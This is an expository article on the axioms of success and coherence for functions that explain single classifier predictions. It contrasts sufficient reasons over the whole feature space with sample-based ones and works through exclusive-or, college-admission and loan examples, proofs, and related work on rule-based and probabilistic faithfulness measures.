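# Success and coherence as formal requirements on explanations of single predictions

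## Classifiers, explanations and the functions that produce them

Success and coherence are formal properties that researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have proposed for explanation functions. An explanation function takes an input that a classifier has labelled and returns the parts of the input that account for the label. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the function might return "unemployed". Success requires the function to return at least one explanation for every input. Coherence rules out explanations of different labels that could both apply to the same input. A function with access to the classifier's behaviour on all possible inputs can meet both requirements, but this is much harder for a function that uses only a dataset, as many practical ones do.

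The definitions come from logic-based work on classifiers with discrete inputs. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) starts from a finite set of features, each with a finite range of at least two values, and a finite set of at least two classes. A literal is a feature paired with one of its values, such as (milk, 1), or milk = 1 for short. An instance gives a value to every feature, and the feature space is the set of all instances. With n two-valued features, it has 2ⁿ members. A classifier κ is a function that assigns a class to every instance in the feature space, including those nobody has observed.

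We can treat an instance as a set of literals. A set of literals matches an instance if the instance contains every literal in the set. A set of literals is consistent if it never gives one feature two values. Any consistent set matches at least one instance, since the remaining features can be given any values.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, use a college-admission example borrowed from Darwiche and Hirth. Each applicant has four yes-or-no features: passing the entrance exam, applying for the first time, having work experience, and having good grades. In effect, the classifier admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of work experience, good grades, or an earlier application. It rejects everyone else, so it admits seven of the sixteen possible instances.

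An explainer is a function that maps each instance to a set of explanations, and each explanation is itself a set of literals. If the explainer returns the empty set, it has given no explanation, but if it returns a set whose only member is the empty explanation, it has given one explanation, which mentions no feature. Amgoud (2021) notes in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* that the empty explanation is correct only when the classifier gives every instance the same class.

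Nothing so far requires the explanations to be any good. A function that returns literals at random is an explainer too.

### Sufficient reasons

The explanations in this literature answer the question "why this class?" by naming literals that are enough to guarantee it. A set of literals E is a sufficient reason for the class of an instance x when two conditions hold:

- E ⊆ x, so that every literal in E is true of the instance;
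- for every instance y in the feature space, if E ⊆ y, then κ(y) = κ(x).

The classifier admits a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has work experience but poor grades. The set {exam = 1} matches eight of the sixteen instances. The classifier rejects one of those eight, a first-time applicant with neither work experience nor good grades, so {exam = 1} is not a sufficient reason. The set {exam = 1, work = 1} matches four instances, and the classifier admits all of them, so this set is a sufficient reason.

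{exam = 1, work = 1, grades = 0} is also a sufficient reason, although the poor grades contribute nothing. Adding a literal of x to a sufficient reason can only shrink the set of instances that it matches, so the guarantee still holds. A minimal sufficient reason is one from which no literal can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Our applicant has exactly one, {exam = 1, work = 1}. An applicant who passed the exam, has applied before, and has both work experience and good grades has three, because passing the exam forms a minimal sufficient reason with any one of the other three facts. An explainer therefore returns a set of explanations.

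Terminology varies between papers. Amgoud and her co-authors call a sufficient reason a "weak abductive explanation" and a minimal sufficient reason an "abductive explanation". Others use the term "prime implicant explanation". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some reserve "sufficient reason" for the minimal kind.

### The same definition on a sample

The second condition ranges over the entire feature space. If y ranges only over a sample, meaning some subset of the feature space, the result is a sample-based sufficient reason, a set of literals of x that guarantee its class among the instances of the sample. The sample may be a training set, another dataset, or a batch of artificial inputs generated near x, as in the explainers LIME and Anchors.

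The exclusive-or classifier is the smallest case in which the two notions differ. It takes two binary features and returns class 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In the example that Amgoud and colleagues use throughout their paper, the sample contains only (0,0) and (0,1).

| Instance | f1 | f2 | Class | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
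| x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Four subsets of x1 are candidate explanations for why it belongs to class 0. Over the whole feature space, the empty set fails because both classes occur. The set {f1 = 0} fails because it also matches x2, and {f2 = 0} fails because it also matches x3; both instances have class 1. Only {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} remains, because the function is exclusive-or and neither feature alone determines the class.

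On the sample, x2 still eliminates the empty set and {f1 = 0}, but x3 is absent, so nothing eliminates {f2 = 0}. That makes it the minimal sample-based sufficient reason, and the correct answer, {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}, appears to include f1 = 0 unnecessarily. An explainer that returns only minimal reasons would therefore return {f2 = 0} from the sample and {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} from the whole space. Adding x3 to the sample would eliminate {f2 = 0}.

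Every sufficient reason over the whole space is also one on any sample, because there are fewer instances to check. The converse fails, and someone who sees only the sample cannot tell which reasons hold over the whole space. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, construct a classifier on four binary features that returns 1 when f1 and f2 are both 1 or when f3 and f4 are both 1. For the instance (1,1,1,1), a sample of six instances yields two minimal reasons, {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} and {f1 = 1}. The first holds over the whole space, but the second holds only on the sample, which happens to contain no instance with f1 = 1 and f2 = 0. Of the eight instances in the feature space with f1 = 1, three belong to class 0.

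### Why use a sample at all

The chief reason is computational complexity. For an arbitrary classifier whose full description is available and which a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, testing whether a given set of literals is a sufficient reason over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete, a result that Cooper and Amgoud take from earlier work. One instance that satisfies the literals but receives a different class is enough to show that a candidate is wrong. Confirming that a candidate is right requires establishing that no such instance exists, and unless P = NP, no algorithm can do that in polynomial time for every such classifier.

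Finding a sufficient reason is trivial because the whole instance x is always one, since only x itself contains all of x. Checking whether anything shorter is sufficient is difficult.

If the classifier is a black box, which one can query but cannot write down as a formula, the only way to confirm that a candidate explanation is sufficient is to query every instance it matches. A candidate that fixes three of thirty binary features matches 2²⁷ instances, or about 134 million.

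On a sample of m instances with n features, the same test takes O(mn) time. It compares each instance with the candidate's literals, of which there are at most n, and checks the class of each instance that matches. For thirty features and ten thousand instances, that is at most 300,000 comparisons. To find a minimal reason, one starts from the full instance and tries deleting each literal in turn, keeping the deletion if the remaining literals still pass the test. This procedure takes n tests, and so O(mn²) time, and does not use the internal workings of the classifier.

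These figures overstate the case for using samples in some settings. Co-NP-completeness applies to arbitrary classifiers, but exact explanation over the whole space is feasible for some families of models, including decision trees. Amgoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that formally correct methods had succeeded only on relatively small neural networks.

They also mention a more principled but less persuasive argument, that a model learned from a dataset can appropriately be explained from one. The exclusive-or classifier has a definite output at (1,0) whether or not the dataset includes that instance, so an explanation that is false at (1,0) misdescribes the classifier.

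Some points of the feature space may correspond to nothing real. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a constraint that only women can be pregnant. A counterexample that involves a pregnant man does not matter, and a sample of real cases will not contain one. But a sample also omits many possible instances that happened not to turn up. Cooper and Amgoud instead rule out impossible instances by stating the constraints explicitly and searching all the instances that satisfy them.

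Sample-based reasons also tend to be shorter. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), prove that every minimal sufficient reason contains a minimal sample-based one. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but the one in the exclusive-or example was short only because the counterexample was missing.

### Judging an explainer by axioms

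Researchers usually compare explainers by running each on some datasets and reporting scores. In the axiomatic method, they instead state properties that an explainer ought to have and determine which explainers have them. "Axiom" here means a desirable property, not a self-evident truth. Each axiom covers every classifier, sample and instance, so showing that an explainer satisfies it requires a proof. One counterexample, possibly with just two features and three instances, is enough to show a violation.

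Feasibility and validity are two axioms that recur in this literature. Feasibility requires an explanation to contain only literals of the instance it explains. Validity requires that no instance in the sample match the explanation and have a different class. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer satisfies both exactly when everything it returns is a sample-based sufficient reason. The proof is little more than a comparison of definitions, since the two axioms restate the two conditions for such a reason. Results of this form are useful because a list of axioms describes a whole family of explainers, including ones nobody has built yet. Elsewhere the method yields impossibility theorems, which establish that no explainer can satisfy certain axioms together. A benchmark cannot establish this, because a poor score does not rule out a better design.

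Amgoud and Ben-Naim defend the approach from experience. Existing metrics had shown LIME and Anchors to be efficient, but Narodytska and colleagues (2019) then found counter-intuitive results in both. Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that the metrics were not enough to judge an explainer's quality. This is true of the metrics then in use, but it doesn't show that measurement in general is inadequate. Narodytska and colleagues found the results by measuring, with a technique called model counting. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) make the milder claim that axioms allow an evaluation "that goes beyond empirical performance alone".

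The axiomatic method does not distinguish an explainer that violates an axiom on one instance in a million from one that violates it on every second instance, because both simply fail the axiom. How often violations occur in practice is an empirical question. A theorem also cannot settle whether a property is worth having, which has to be argued on other grounds.

### Where the two properties came from

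Leila Amgoud, a computer scientist at the French research organisation CNRS in Toulouse, wrote or co-wrote every paper in the line of work that led to the present definitions. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan proposed axioms for explainers of single instances in 2019, before she did. Coherence first appears in her work as a result about existing explanations. *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (Amgoud, September 2021) distinguishes "absolute" explanations, which draw on the whole feature space, from "plausible" ones, which draw on part of it. It shows that absolute explanations are coherent and that plausible ones may not be.

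By November of that year, Amgoud had included both properties in a list of seven that she presented in a talk, with success still called "non-emptyness". Her example was a classifier that predicts whether a person will go hiking. It predicts that one person will not hike, and the explanation is that he is not on vacation. It predicts that another will hike, and the explanation is that she has no meeting. Both explanations apply to anyone who is not on vacation and has no meeting, but they support opposite predictions.

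Amgoud and Ben-Naim turned the list into ten axioms the following year, but for a different kind of explainer, one that takes a class and returns reasons why the classifier assigns that class in general. Success therefore required only one reason per class, and a separate axiom, representativity, required every instance of the class to match some reason. When success was later applied to single instances, it covered most of what representativity had required, because each instance now needed its own explanation.

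In 2023, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier adapted success and coherence to instances explained from a sample, and showed that explainers restricted to minimal sample-based reasons cannot guarantee both. In a conference paper the same year, Cooper and Amgoud included the two properties among seven for classifiers whose features obey constraints. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui included them among ten axioms in 2024, and determined which combinations of the ten are possible for explainers that satisfy feasibility and validity. In 2026, Amgoud and Cooper proposed nine axioms for counterfactual explainers, which describe how a decision could have been different. The nine include success but not coherence.

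## Success, and why it does not mean correctness

L(x) denotes the set of explanations that an explainer L returns for an instance x, with the classifier and any sample held fixed. L satisfies success when L(x) ≠ ∅ for every instance x to be explained.

Success places no restriction on what L(x) contains, although the name suggests that the explainer has found a good explanation. An explainer that returns {milk = 0} for every animal satisfies success, even though antelopes give milk. Defining success as "an explanation exists and is correct" merges it with other axioms, which an explainer can satisfy or violate separately.

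*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* motivates success with the example of a customer whose loan application a bank has refused. She needs some explanation, and laws in some places may entitle her to one. The axiom does little to distinguish reliable explainers from unreliable ones. All eleven explanation functions that Cooper and Amgoud compare satisfy it, but five of them work from a sample and can return explanations that are false elsewhere in the feature space.

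The opposite failure is equally easy to construct. Amgoud and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the empty set for every instance satisfies seven of their ten axioms. Several of the seven begin "every explanation in L(x) must", and an explainer that returns no explanations cannot break a rule of that form. It violates the other three, which are success and two completeness axioms. One completeness axiom requires the explainer to return every sufficient reason over the sample, and the other requires every sufficient reason over the feature space. Both imply success, because the whole instance is always a sufficient reason.

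### Returning nothing and returning an empty explanation

An explainer that returns ∅ violates success. One that returns {∅}, whose only member is the empty explanation, satisfies success but violates non-triviality, the axiom that no member of L(x) is empty. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* calls the same requirement "explainability".

For the refused applicant, ∅ means that the bank gives no reason, while {∅} amounts to the claim that the model refuses everyone, whatever their details.

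The empty explanation can pass every check on a sample and still be false. Suppose the model refused all hundred applications in the sample. No sampled instance contradicts the empty explanation, so it is the only minimal sample-based sufficient reason for each refusal. An explainer restricted to minimal reasons would return {∅} for every application and satisfy success each time. Cooper and Amgoud exclude this case by assuming that every class occurs in the sample, which means that the empty explanation always matches an instance of another class. Amgoud and colleagues do not make this assumption, and non-triviality is not among their ten axioms.

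### Feasibility, validity and irreducibility

Feasibility and validity, the two axioms that together pick out sample-based sufficient reasons, restrict the contents of L(x), and so does irreducibility. In symbols, they require the following of every explanation E in L(x):

- **Feasibility:** E ⊆ x.
- **Validity:** no instance y in the sample has both E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x).
- **Irreducibility:** for every literal l in E, some instance y in the sample has both E \ {l} ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x).

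Irreducibility means that if any literal l were dropped, the rest of the explanation would match an instance of another class.

The exclusive-or classifier shows that one of these axioms can hold while another fails. The sample again contains only x1 = (0,0), of class 0, and x2 = (0,1), of class 1. The table lists six possible outputs for x1 and whether each meets the requirements at that instance.

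| Output for x1 | Success | Non-triviality | Feasibility | Validity | Irreducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {∅} | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| {{f1 = 0}} | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| {{f1 = 1}} | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {{f2 = 0}} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {{f1 = 0, f2 = 0}} | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The explanation {f1 = 1} is valid because no sampled instance has f1 = 1, so none can contradict it. But it is false of x1, so an explanation must be feasible as well as valid.

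The explanation {f1 = 0} is invalid because it matches x2, yet it counts as irreducible. The same is true of every invalid explanation. If an instance of another class matches E, it still matches after any literal is deleted from E, so every literal passes the test. Irreducibility is therefore a useful requirement only for explanations that are already valid. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an explainer satisfies feasibility, validity and irreducibility exactly when every explanation it returns is a minimal sample-based sufficient reason.

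The last two rows matter most for correctness. {f2 = 0} meets all five requirements although it is false at (1,0). The correct answer, {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}, fails irreducibility because the sample lacks the instance that would show that f1 = 0 is necessary. Amgoud and colleagues also define strong irreducibility, which allows that instance to come from anywhere in the feature space. The correct answer satisfies this version.

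All of these axioms concern the classifier's output. If a model wrongly labels a dolphin as a fish, a valid explanation gives literals that go with the label "fish" in the sample, and the check does not use the animal's true class.

### Instances outside the sample

The 2024 definition that Amgoud and colleagues use limits an explainer to questions about instances in the sample. Success therefore does not guarantee an explanation for a new applicant whose details are not in the bank's dataset.

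The definition of a sample-based sufficient reason also covers an applicant outside the sample, and Cooper and Amgoud apply it to such instances. At least one explanation always exists, because no sampled instance contains all the literals of the new one. But that explanation may rest on no data at all, whereas every feasible explanation of a sampled instance matches at least that instance. In the exclusive-or example, the instance (1,0) has class 1 and lies outside the sample. Its only minimal sample-based reason is {f1 = 1}, which matches neither sampled instance and fails at (1,1), which has class 0.

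The bank could query the model on the new applicant and add her to the sample, so that success applies to her. But a larger sample can invalidate explanations the bank has already given to others, just as adding (1,0) to the exclusive-or sample eliminates {f2 = 0}.

### Representativity

An explainer of whole classes needs only one reason per class to satisfy success. In the college-admission example, it could return {exam = 1, first-time = 0} as its only reason for "admit". That reason is correct, but it matches only four of the seven admitted instances. The other three are first-time applicants, and the output gives no reason for admitting them.

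Unlike success, representativity requires every instance of a class to match some reason for that class. It implies success because a classifier, as defined in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, assigns each class to at least one instance, so each class must have at least one reason. The admission example shows that success does not imply representativity.

Success for single instances has a similar effect only if feasibility also holds. Without feasibility, the explanations given for the instances of a class might not match any instance in that class.

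An explainer can cover every instance and still give incorrect reasons. For example, an explainer that gives the empty reason for both "admit" and "reject" satisfies representativity, because the empty reason matches everything. Coherence rules out this explainer because it forbids reasons for opposite classes from applying to the same applicant.

Amgoud and colleagues use this observation to prove that success, feasibility and coherence together imply validity. Suppose an explainer gives x an explanation E, and E also matches y, a sampled instance of another class. By success, y has an explanation E′, and by feasibility, E′ ⊆ y. Both E and E′ are then subsets of y, so they do not contradict each other on any feature, although they explain different classes. This violates coherence, so no such y can exist.

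The argument depends on success, because if the explainer could leave y unexplained, there would be no E′ for E to conflict with. *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* proves a similar result for whole classes, with representativity in place of success. The reasons in that result must cover the entire feature space, so it establishes correctness everywhere, whereas the result for a sample establishes correctness only on that sample.

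### The deletion algorithm

The deletion algorithm, the O(mn²) procedure from the previous section, starts from the full instance and tries removing each literal in turn. It puts a literal back if the remaining set is not valid on the sample.

The result is always valid, because the algorithm never moves from a valid set to an invalid one. One pass is also enough to make it irreducible. If removing a literal would make the set match an instance of another class, removing that literal later, from a smaller set, would do the same.

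On the six-instance sample from Cooper and Amgoud, the classifier returns 1 when f1 = f2 = 1 or f3 = f4 = 1. The order of deletion determines which of the two minimal reasons the algorithm finds for the instance x5 = (1,1,1,1).

| Instance | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
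| x5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only x1, x2 and x3 can block a removal, since only they belong to class 0. Suppose that the algorithm goes through the features in the order f1, f2, f3, f4:

1. Without f1 = 1, the remaining set is {f2 = 1, f3 = 1, f4 = 1}. None of x1, x2 and x3 has f3 and f4 both equal to 1, so the removal stands.
2. Without f2 = 1, the remaining set is {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, and the removal stands for the same reason.
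3. Without f3 = 1, the remaining set is {f4 = 1}, which matches x2. The algorithm restores f3 = 1.
4. Without f4 = 1, the remaining set is {f3 = 1}, which matches x3. The algorithm restores f4 = 1.

The result is {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, a sufficient reason over the whole feature space.

In the reverse order, the algorithm first removes f4 = 1 and then f3 = 1. Both removals stand, because f1 = 1 remains and no sampled instance of class 0 has f1 = 1. The set is now {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}, which is also a sufficient reason over the whole space. The algorithm then removes f2 = 1 for the same reason. It keeps f1 = 1, because removing it would leave the empty set, which matches x1. The result, {f1 = 1}, is not a sufficient reason over the whole space, because (1,0,0,0) satisfies it and the classifier returns 0 there.

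The algorithm reached a correct explanation, then discarded a literal needed for correctness. It would have kept f2 = 1 if the sample had included any of (1,0,0,0), (1,0,0,1) or (1,0,1,0), the three instances at which {f1 = 1} fails.

The algorithm reaches {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} in eight of the twenty-four possible orders. It can remove f1 = 1 only while f3 = 1 and f4 = 1 are both still present, so it must try f1 before both of them. The other sixteen orders lead to {f1 = 1}. In every order, the output is non-empty, feasible, valid and irreducible.

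### Globally consistent rules

Other researchers have defined something very close to validity under different names. In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) explain credit-risk predictions with rules that are conjunctions of conditions on the features. In the version they circulated in 2019, they require each rule to be relevant, meaning it applies to the person in question and predicts the label the model gave. They also require it to be globally consistent, meaning the model gave that same label to everyone in the dataset to whom the rule applies.

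For conditions of the form "feature = value", relevance corresponds to feasibility and global consistency to validity. "Global" here contrasts with methods such as LIME, which approximate a model only near the instance they explain. The word can mislead, because the consistency check covers only the dataset. Rudin and Shaposhnik claim that their rules "cannot be contradicted using past data".

*Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) builds on this work. It quotes a rule from a dataset published by the credit-scoring company FICO. The rule covers 594 people whose external risk estimate was at most 63 and whose credit files had an average age of at most 48 months. The model predicted that all 594 would default. The number of people a rule covers is called its support. Large support gives some evidence that the rule will hold for new applicants, whereas a rule that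 covers one person is consistent with the data almost automatically.

Rudin and Shaposhnik look for rules with few conditions and large support. Finding the rule with the fewest conditions is a set-cover problem, and they prove the general task NP-hard. It is a set-cover problem because every instance of the opposite class must fail at least one of the rule's conditions. The deletion algorithm is faster because it only finds a rule from which no condition can be dropped, which may not be the shortest rule.

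In the six-instance sample, searching for a short rule favours the false explanation. The condition f1 = 1 alone excludes x1, x2 and x3, while a rule without it needs both f3 = 1 and f4 = 1 to exclude all three. Support does not favour the true explanation either, since {f1 = 1} and {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} each match two instances.

In this work, success depends on whether a rule exists. Rudin and Shaposhnik observe that a consistent rule is always available if the rule may use both values of every binary feature, because its conditions can then describe the person completely. But they also allow a cap on the number of conditions, which can leave some people without a rule. For example, if the dataset contains all four instances of the exclusive-or classifier and rules are limited to one condition, no consistent rule exists for any of the four. Peng and colleagues report that consistent rules of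 limited length usually have small support, if any exist, and they propose increasing support by allowing some exceptions.

Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule can fit the model's output without reflecting how the model works. In their example, the model predicts default for everyone with a short credit history, which could be true even if the model never uses the length of the credit history. An example from Cooper and Amgoud shows the same problem. The classifier returns 1 exactly when f1 = 0 and ignores f2. On a sample that contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), one minimal reason for the class of (0,1) is {f2 = 1}, since no other sampled instance has f2 = 1. This explanation is feasible, valid and irreducible, but it uses a feature the classifier ignores. A minimal sufficient reason over the whole feature space cannot include an ignored feature, because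 the reason would still be sufficient without it.

### Consistency and sufficiency as probabilities

Validity fails as soon as one sampled instance contradicts an explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, replace this all-or-nothing test with two probabilities. They assume that the explainer gives exactly one explanation e(x) to every instance, so their framework builds in success from the start. They also assume a distribution μ, which describes the instances that arise in use. In the notation used here, with y drawn from μ:

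- consistency at x = Pr(κ(y) = κ(x) | e(y) = e(x));
- sufficiency at x = Pr(κ(y) = κ(x) | e(x) applies to y).

Suppose an explainer justifies labelling a photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency compares that photograph only with others given the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose label the explainer justified by pointing to a baobab tree.

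Sufficiency is the graded counterpart of validity. If μ gives positive probability to the instances in the sample and no others, a feasible explanation of a sampled instance has sufficiency 1 exactly when it is valid. If μ gives positive probability to every instance in the feature space, the explanation has sufficiency 1 exactly when it is a sufficient reason on that space. In the six-instance example, the false explanation {f1 = 1} has sufficiency 1 under the uniform distribution on the sample and 5/8 under the uniform distribution on all sixteen instances.

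An explanation can have perfect consistency and still be invalid. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors, which searches for rules that hold with high probability, on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 38-year-old man in farming and fishing, whom the model placed in the lower income group, Anchors returned a rule that applied to 7,438 of the test records. The model placed 389 of these in the higher group, so the rule's sufficiency was about 0.95. But 2,364 records received this rule as their explanation, and the model placed all of them in the lower group, so consistency was 1. A stricter setting of Anchors gave a longer rule, with 35 exceptions among 1,690 records. Both rules are invalid on the test set because they have exceptions, but the second has a higher sufficiency, about 0.98.

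Measuring sufficiency requires knowing whether an explanation applies to other instances. This is easy to determine when the explanation is a set of literals. LIME and SHAP instead assign weights to features, and it is often unclear which other instances the weights apply to. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* therefore assesses LIME and SHAP only by consistency. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

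Both measures also have to be estimated from a finite number of instances. For each sampled instance, the estimator that Dasgupta and colleagues propose finds the others to which its explanation applies and computes the share with the same class. If there are no others, the estimator scores the instance as zero, whereas the validity axiom counts it as a pass.

One test of the estimator used a classifier of film reviews. An explainer that highlights every word of a review has consistency and sufficiency of 1 by definition, because only a review with the same set of words can share its explanation. Its estimated score on both measures was 0, because no explanation occurred twice. Anchors scored 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency, and an explainer that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. A low estimate can therefore mean that an explainer is unfaithful or that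 its explanations are too specific to check.

More data improves the estimate when explanations recur. In an experiment with decision trees that served as their own explanations, the true scores were again 1. For the smallest tree, which had 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate with very few records. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 records.

In some settings, no finite sample is enough to determine an explainer's sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many possible instances, two explainers can return identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, although one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. In a finite feature space, querying the classifier on every instance would distinguish them, but sampling is meant to avoid that exhaustive search.

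## Coherence between explanations of different classes

Feasibility, validity and irreducibility apply to each explanation separately, whereas coherence applies to pairs. An explainer L satisfies coherence when the following holds for all instances x and x′ that it has to explain:

- if κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), then for every E in L(x) and every E′ in L(x′), the set E ∪ E′ is inconsistent.

Coherence requires that, for any two explanations E and E′ of different classes, at least one feature has different values in E and E′. Equivalently, no instance in the feature space matches both explanations, since every consistent set of literals matches some instance. Two explanations of different classes clash if some instance matches both.

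That instance need not be x or x′, or belong to the sample. The definition does not depend on its class, so anyone who has the explanations and the classes they support can look for clashes without querying the classifier. Ten thousand instances, split evenly between two classes and with one explanation each, give 25 million pairs to compare, and each comparison involves at most n features. A large enough group of loan applicants could look for clashes among the explanations in their letters from the bank.

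An explainer that leaves one of two classes unexplained satisfies coherence whatever it returns for the other, because there are no pairs of explanations to compare. This would happen if a bank explained only its refusals. Self-contradictory explanations would also satisfy coherence, because their union with any other explanation is inconsistent. In the version for whole classes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, a reason may be any set of literals, including {exam = 1, exam = 0}. Feasibility excludes this reason, because it requires each reason to match some instance of its class.

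### Identical, nested and compatible explanations

Amgoud and colleagues (2023) list three situations that coherence prevents. They illustrate the third with a bank that accepts one customer because of his age and refuses another because of her salary. The same age and salary conditions can also illustrate the other two.

| Situation | Reason for accepting one customer | Reason for refusing another | Who matches both |
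|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | aged 45 or under | aged 45 or under | everyone aged 45 or under |
| Nested | aged 45 or under | aged 45 or under, and earns 50,000 or less | everyone who matches the longer reason |
| Merely compatible | aged 45 or under | earns 50,000 or less | for example, a 30-year-old who earns 40,000 |

(Each condition counts as a literal if "aged 45 or under" and "earns 50,000 or less" are yes-or-no features.)

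Amgoud and colleagues consider identical and nested reasons unacceptable because the same information should not lead to different predictions. The compatible reasons also conflict, even though one concerns age and the other salary. One implies that the 30-year-old should get the loan and the other that he should be refused it, but the model will make only one decision about him.

If an explainer already satisfies feasibility and validity, coherence further excludes only the compatible case. Suppose the reason for accepting x is identical to the reason for refusing x′, or is contained in it. By feasibility, the reason for refusing x′ is part of x′, so the reason for accepting x also matches x′. Since x′ is a sampled instance of the other class, the reason for accepting x is invalid. The same argument applies with x and x′ exchanged.

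Two valid explanations for different classes can clash only outside the sample, since a sampled instance that matched both would contradict one of them. Amgoud and colleagues (2024) give an example from a dataset of 101 zoo animals, where {milk = 1} is a minimal reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal and {feathers = 1} is one for classifying the crow as a bird. Both explanations are valid, and no animal in the dataset both has feathers and gives milk. They still clash, because the feature space contains instances with both properties.

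*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) discusses a weaker property, "consistency", which requires only that explanations for different classes be distinct. They may still be nested or compatible. The paper also covers data such as texts and graphs, in which one instance can be part of another. In AIDS, a dataset of molecules, 47% of the pairs in which one molecule contains another have different labels. In such a pair, even a complete description of the smaller molecule also applies to the larger one. This cannot happen with a fixed list of features, because any two instances differ on at least one feature, so their complete descriptions contradict each other.

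### Explanations of the same class

Coherence requires E ∪ E′ to be inconsistent when E and E′ explain different classes. Some descriptions of it can be misread as requiring explanations to agree with one another. In slides for a talk, Amgoud (2022) glosses it as "Consistency of a set of explanations", and the 2024 paper calls it "global consistency". These descriptions fit the formal condition if one reads each explanation E as a rule of the form "any instance that matches E belongs to class c". The rules are consistent as a set when no instance falls under rules for two different classes, which requires explanations of different classes to contradict each other.

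Explanations of the same class may contradict each other or overlap, because coherence applies only when κ(x) ≠ κ(x′). In the exclusive-or classifier, (0,0) and (1,1) both belong to class 0. Over the whole feature space, their only sufficient reasons are {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} and {f1 = 1, f2 = 1}, which contradict each other on both features because there are two separate ways to belong to that class. Coherence still holds, because each of these reasons contradicts both of the reasons for class 1, {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} and {f1 = 1, f2 = 0}.

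In the college-admission classifier, by contrast, many applicants match both the reason {exam = 1, work = 1} and the reason {exam = 1, first-time = 0}. This overlap does no harm because both reasons support admission.

A requirement that explanations within a class agree would be a separate axiom. Amgoud and Cooper define one for counterfactual explainers, called "equivalence", which requires instances with the same decision to receive the same explanations. They regard it as suitable for explainers of whole classes. It would often be impossible to satisfy when explaining single instances by sufficient reasons. The instances (0,0) and (1,1) have no literal in common, so they could share only one feasible explanation, the empty one, which is false of this classifier.

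### Two proofs

Sufficient reasons for different classes are never consistent with each other when they are defined over the whole feature space. Let E be a sufficient reason for the class of x and E′ one for the class of x′, with κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), and suppose for contradiction that E ∪ E′ is consistent.

1. Some instance z contains E ∪ E′, because this set is consistent.
2. E matches z, so κ(z) = κ(x).
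3. E′ matches z, so κ(z) = κ(x′).
4. But κ gives z only one class, and κ(x) ≠ κ(x′). So E ∪ E′ cannot be consistent.

The proof does not use minimality, so it covers both long and short sufficient reasons. It fails at steps 2 and 3 for sample-based reasons, because z may lie outside the sample, and neither explanation guarantees anything about instances outside it. In Cooper and Amgoud's comparison of eleven explanation functions, the six that use all possible instances satisfy coherence and the five that use a sample violate it.

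Conversely, the second result is that success, feasibility and coherence together imply validity. As the previous section showed, if an explanation is invalid, some sampled instance contradicts it, and the explanation of that instance conflicts with the invalid one.

All three conditions are necessary. For example, in the exclusive-or sample of x1 = (0,0) and x2 = (0,1), {f1 = 0} is an invalid explanation of x1, but an explainer can return it and still satisfy any two of the conditions.

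| Output for x1 | Output for x2 | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| {{f1 = 0}} | ∅ | success |
| {{f1 = 0}} | {{f1 = 1}} | feasibility |
| {{f1 = 0}} | {{f2 = 1}} | coherence |

The converse of the second result is false. The explanations of the antelope and the crow are feasible and valid, and they clash.

Suppose that the explainer has to explain every instance in the feature space, so that the sample is the whole space. An explanation is then valid if no instance in the space contradicts it. It follows from the two proofs that an explainer satisfying success and feasibility is coherent if and only if all its explanations are sufficient reasons.

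This may be why the abstract of the 2023 paper describes coherence as "correctness of explanations". The description is accurate over the whole feature space, given the other two conditions. But that paper is about explainers that work from a sample, and the equivalence does not hold for them.

### Coherent explanations that are false

In the exclusive-or sample, suppose that an explainer returns {f2 = 0} for x1 and {f2 = 1} for x2. The two explanations are coherent because they contradict each other on f2. They are also feasible, valid and irreducible, and each instance has an explanation. Yet both explanations are false of the classifier, because {f2 = 0} fails at (1,0), as we have seen, and {f2 = 1} fails at (1,1), which belongs to class 0.

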